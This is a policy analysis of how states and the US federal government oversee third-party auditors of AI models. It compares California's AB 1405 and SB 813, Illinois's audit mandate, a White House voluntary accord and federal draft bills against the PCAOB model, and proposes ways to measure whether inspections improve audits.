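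To register, auditors must list their accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state will publish this information, although auditors can remove trade secrets from their procedures. Buyers would for the first time have an official place to compare auditors' methods. But the register records what auditors report about themselves. Registration involves no exam or trial audit, and the website must include a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group whose staff testified on the California bills, therefore overstates the register's role when it describes the two laws as creating a licensing process.

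The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor can't have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though ordinary payment by the client doesn't count. It can't audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, which would rule out the conflict in Desai's example. Someone who worked on the audited matter for the client in the previous 12 months can't join the audit team. Auditors can't discuss future employment with the client during the audit, but they can the day after they finish. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

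The state can remove an auditor who breaks these rules and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the law does not require it to inspect audits otherwise. Clients have little reason to complain about a lenient report, and outsiders may never see the report, because the auditor must give it only to the client. New York's experience with complaints is also not encouraging. The most useful complaints may come from the auditor's own employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

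Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy. Two firms doing the same kind of AI audit could therefore answer to different authorities.

California's other law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), lets auditors seek a stronger form of recognition. The same agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their methods, and the agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from clients. Clients may pay an IVO at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

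The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after false statements, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. These checks are more substantial than registration, but the law doesn't set a date for the first designation, and no developer has to hire an IVO.

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits, first with a full defence and later with a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The final law says only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. This removes much of the sceptics' objection to the bill, but it also gives developers much less reason to pay for an IVO.

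### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois took the opposite approach by requiring audits without vetting the auditors. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first American state law to require third-party audits of AI models.

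The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed defines these mainly as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Developers write their own frameworks, so a company that sets modest targets will find it easier to pass. The audit doesn't cover smaller-scale harms, such as those from biased hiring software.

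That version of the bill also required auditors to have experience working with specialists in advanced-model safety. The developer and the auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. But the developer chose the auditor, and no state body had to check the choice in advance.

Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. An official who suspects an auditor did poor work may therefore be unable to check the redacted passages for evidence.

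The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The senate's version applied the penalties to developers rather than auditors. A careless auditor might lose clients or face a lawsuit, but the bill created no register of auditors from which the state could remove it.

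Virginia has only ordered a study of whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), passed as HB 797, assigns the study to a legislative commission. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether to license IVOs and which agency could do it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The act contains no independence rules or penalties, and lawmakers budgeted $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

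### Audits before vetting

Illinois's first compulsory audits will begin a year before California has to open its register. California's criteria for IVOs are due the day the Illinois duty starts. Unless California finishes early, Illinois developers will choose their first auditors before any state has designated one. They also won't have to use a designated auditor later.

California could have a similar gap within its own borders. AB 1405 expressly doesn't delay audits that other laws require before 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that another new law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Unregistered auditors could do any of these audits due before the register opens.

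A short gap between the first audits and detailed criteria is not necessarily a mistake, because officials could learn from the early audits what competent work looks like. But they can learn this only if auditors keep good records and someone has the right to read them. Illinois could fix much of the problem by giving a small team of state inspectors access to the unredacted reports and working papers.

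### The White House accord

Federal policy currently relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

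The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies have now agreed that by 31 December they will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies have no deadline for completing an audit.

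The deadline for hiring the auditors is, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls. An auditor hired by then could give useful advice on the standards, but would later be checking a system it had helped design. A company could also keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit that finishes in 2028.

The December deadlines, as Stan reports them, also don't resolve Desai's objection that the accord fails to define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai's firm sells such audits, but the objection is correct, because even a consultancy that had never tested a model would count as an external auditor.

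The table compares the schemes described so far, except for Virginia's study.

| Scheme | Who may audit | Who checks the auditors | Sanctions | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, for company accounts | Registered firms | PCAOB inspectors | Fines, bans, loss of registration | Investors see the opinion, inspectors the working papers |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Accredited auditors | A non-profit overseer | Loss of accreditation | The public sees a summary, the board and sometimes regulators the full report |
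| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors, from 2029 | A state agency, after a complaint | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general | The client |
| California SB 813 | Designated IVOs, if a developer wants one | The same agency | Suspension or loss of designation | The state sees yearly reports on the IVO's methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer chooses | No designated body | Fines for the developer | The public and the state see a redacted report |
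| White House accord | Not defined | Nobody | None | The developer's board committee |

### Federal bills

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (GAAIA), a discussion draft by U.S. House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the proposal closest to a PCAOB for AI. It would allow only federally licensed IVOs to carry out the audits it requires. DLA Piper reports that the federal government would also oversee the IVOs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would analyse their reports. An official who could compare reports from several auditors might notice weak work that no single client could see.

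GAAIA would also require more of auditors than Illinois does. Besides checking compliance, an IVO would assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The draft defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $500 million in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the auditor puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. At one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and it fails.

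Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which auditor is right. CDT notes that people don't even agree on the key risks or how they might arise. A licence could show that an IVO employs capable people and follows its procedures, but inspectors would find it hard to call either estimate a deficiency. It would be fairer for them to check whether the auditor had considered the available evidence and explained the estimate.

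Anthropic has circulated a bill that takes a lighter approach, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

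Licensing would give the government the simplest way to remove evaluators who do careless work. Without it, a scheme in which developers also choose the evaluators would rely mostly on reputation, which outsiders can rarely check. But the best evaluators of advanced models include small non-profits, and officials who don't yet know how to recognise a good evaluation could easily license the wrong organisations. As a compromise, the government could let any evaluator register at first, inspect a sample of their work, and begin licensing once inspectors had learned to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

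### Objections to a public overseer

Critics worry that the companies would capture an overseer. AI developers have money, expertise and jobs to offer its staff, and SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. But excluding everyone from the industry would leave an overseer that understood little of what it inspected. Congress addressed this at the PCAOB by reserving two of its five board seats for accountants and closing the other three to them. A levy on listed companies and stockbrokers funds the board, so the board doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms. An AI overseer could copy both rules. It could also forbid inspectors from joining an audit firm or developer for a year after they leave, and wait until the last moment to choose which audits to inspect, so that the choices couldn't leak in advance.

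These rules would do little against political interference. If one official can dismiss the overseer's leaders and cut its budget, developers only need to persuade that official. Fixed terms for the leaders and a budget set for several years would help, though Congress could still abolish the overseer. Publishing inspection results would at least let outsiders notice if an overseer suddenly became lenient.

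Small audit firms have reason to fear the cost of compliance. If it is $50,000 a year, it adds $10,000 to each audit for a firm that does five a year and $500 for a firm that does 100. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors left the American market for auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. The auditors that left were generally of lower quality, and their former clients seem to have got better audits from their new auditors.

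This result is reassuring for accountancy but less so for AI, where some small specialists know more about testing models than the large firms do. An overseer could charge fees in proportion to revenue and inspect small firms less often, as the PCAOB does. California has limited its registration fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Standard forms and shared test facilities would probably save small firms the most, because these firms couldn't afford to develop their own.

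A third difficulty is that few people can audit advanced AI, and an overseer would compete for them with developers and audit firms. Requiring too many audits too soon could cause delays like those with medical devices in the EU. But overseeing the auditors of the most advanced models would take only a small staff. If ten developers each had one audit a year, an overseer that inspected one in five would do two inspections a year. Supervising thousands of audits of hiring tools would take more people, though the work is easier to standardise.

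Developers also object that each state could impose different rules. WilmerHale lists Connecticut and Virginia alongside California as states with IVO laws, although Virginia's act only orders a study. To limit duplication, California's SB 813 directs the agency to accept, as far as practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed let developers comply through a federal law if that law required equivalent audits.

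The governors of California and Illinois don't oppose national rules. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that Newsom called for them when he signed California's two laws, and that Pritzker justified the Illinois law by saying the federal government was unwilling to act. GAAIA would replace some state laws on model development with federal ones. A single national licence would be simpler for developers and auditors, but if Congress overrode the states before federal inspectors were ready, there could be several years with less oversight than the state laws provide.

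### What inspectors would need to measure

Most of the dispute over oversight is about whether inspections would improve AI audits enough to be worth the cost. Nobody has collected the data needed to answer this, but an overseer could start collecting it in its first year.

The oversight body should choose at least some audits at random. The PCAOB's focus on risky cases is a sensible way to find bad work, but it makes the overall quality of audits hard to estimate. Inspectors should repeat the auditor's main tests on a preserved copy of the system instead of only reading the file. They should also record how serious each error was, so that a missing signature doesn't count as much as a missed security flaw. Inspectors should check audits that failed a system too, to catch false alarms.

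To test whether inspections improve audits, the overseer could start inspections at a random half of the audit firms and add the other half a year later. If inspectors then sampled both groups' work from the first year, the difference in quality would show the effect of expecting an inspection. If 30% of audits had a serious deficiency without inspections and 15% had one with them, the overseer would need to examine about 120 audits from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

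Regulators could collect 120 audits of hiring software fairly quickly. With only ten developers of advanced models, each audited once a year, collecting 120 audits would take 12 years, and by then both the models and the tests would have changed. For advanced models, the overseer would learn more by planting known faults in test systems and seeing which auditors find them.

Planted faults would also help to show whether inspections make audits more rigorous. If firms' deficiency rates fell after inspections began but they missed as many planted faults as before, the inspections would have improved little besides the paperwork. If auditors found more of the faults without raising more false alarms, the case for an AI version of the PCAOB would be much stronger than it is now. The overseer should publish these results for each audit firm by name, so that clients and insurers could use them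 even if politicians later weakened the overseer.
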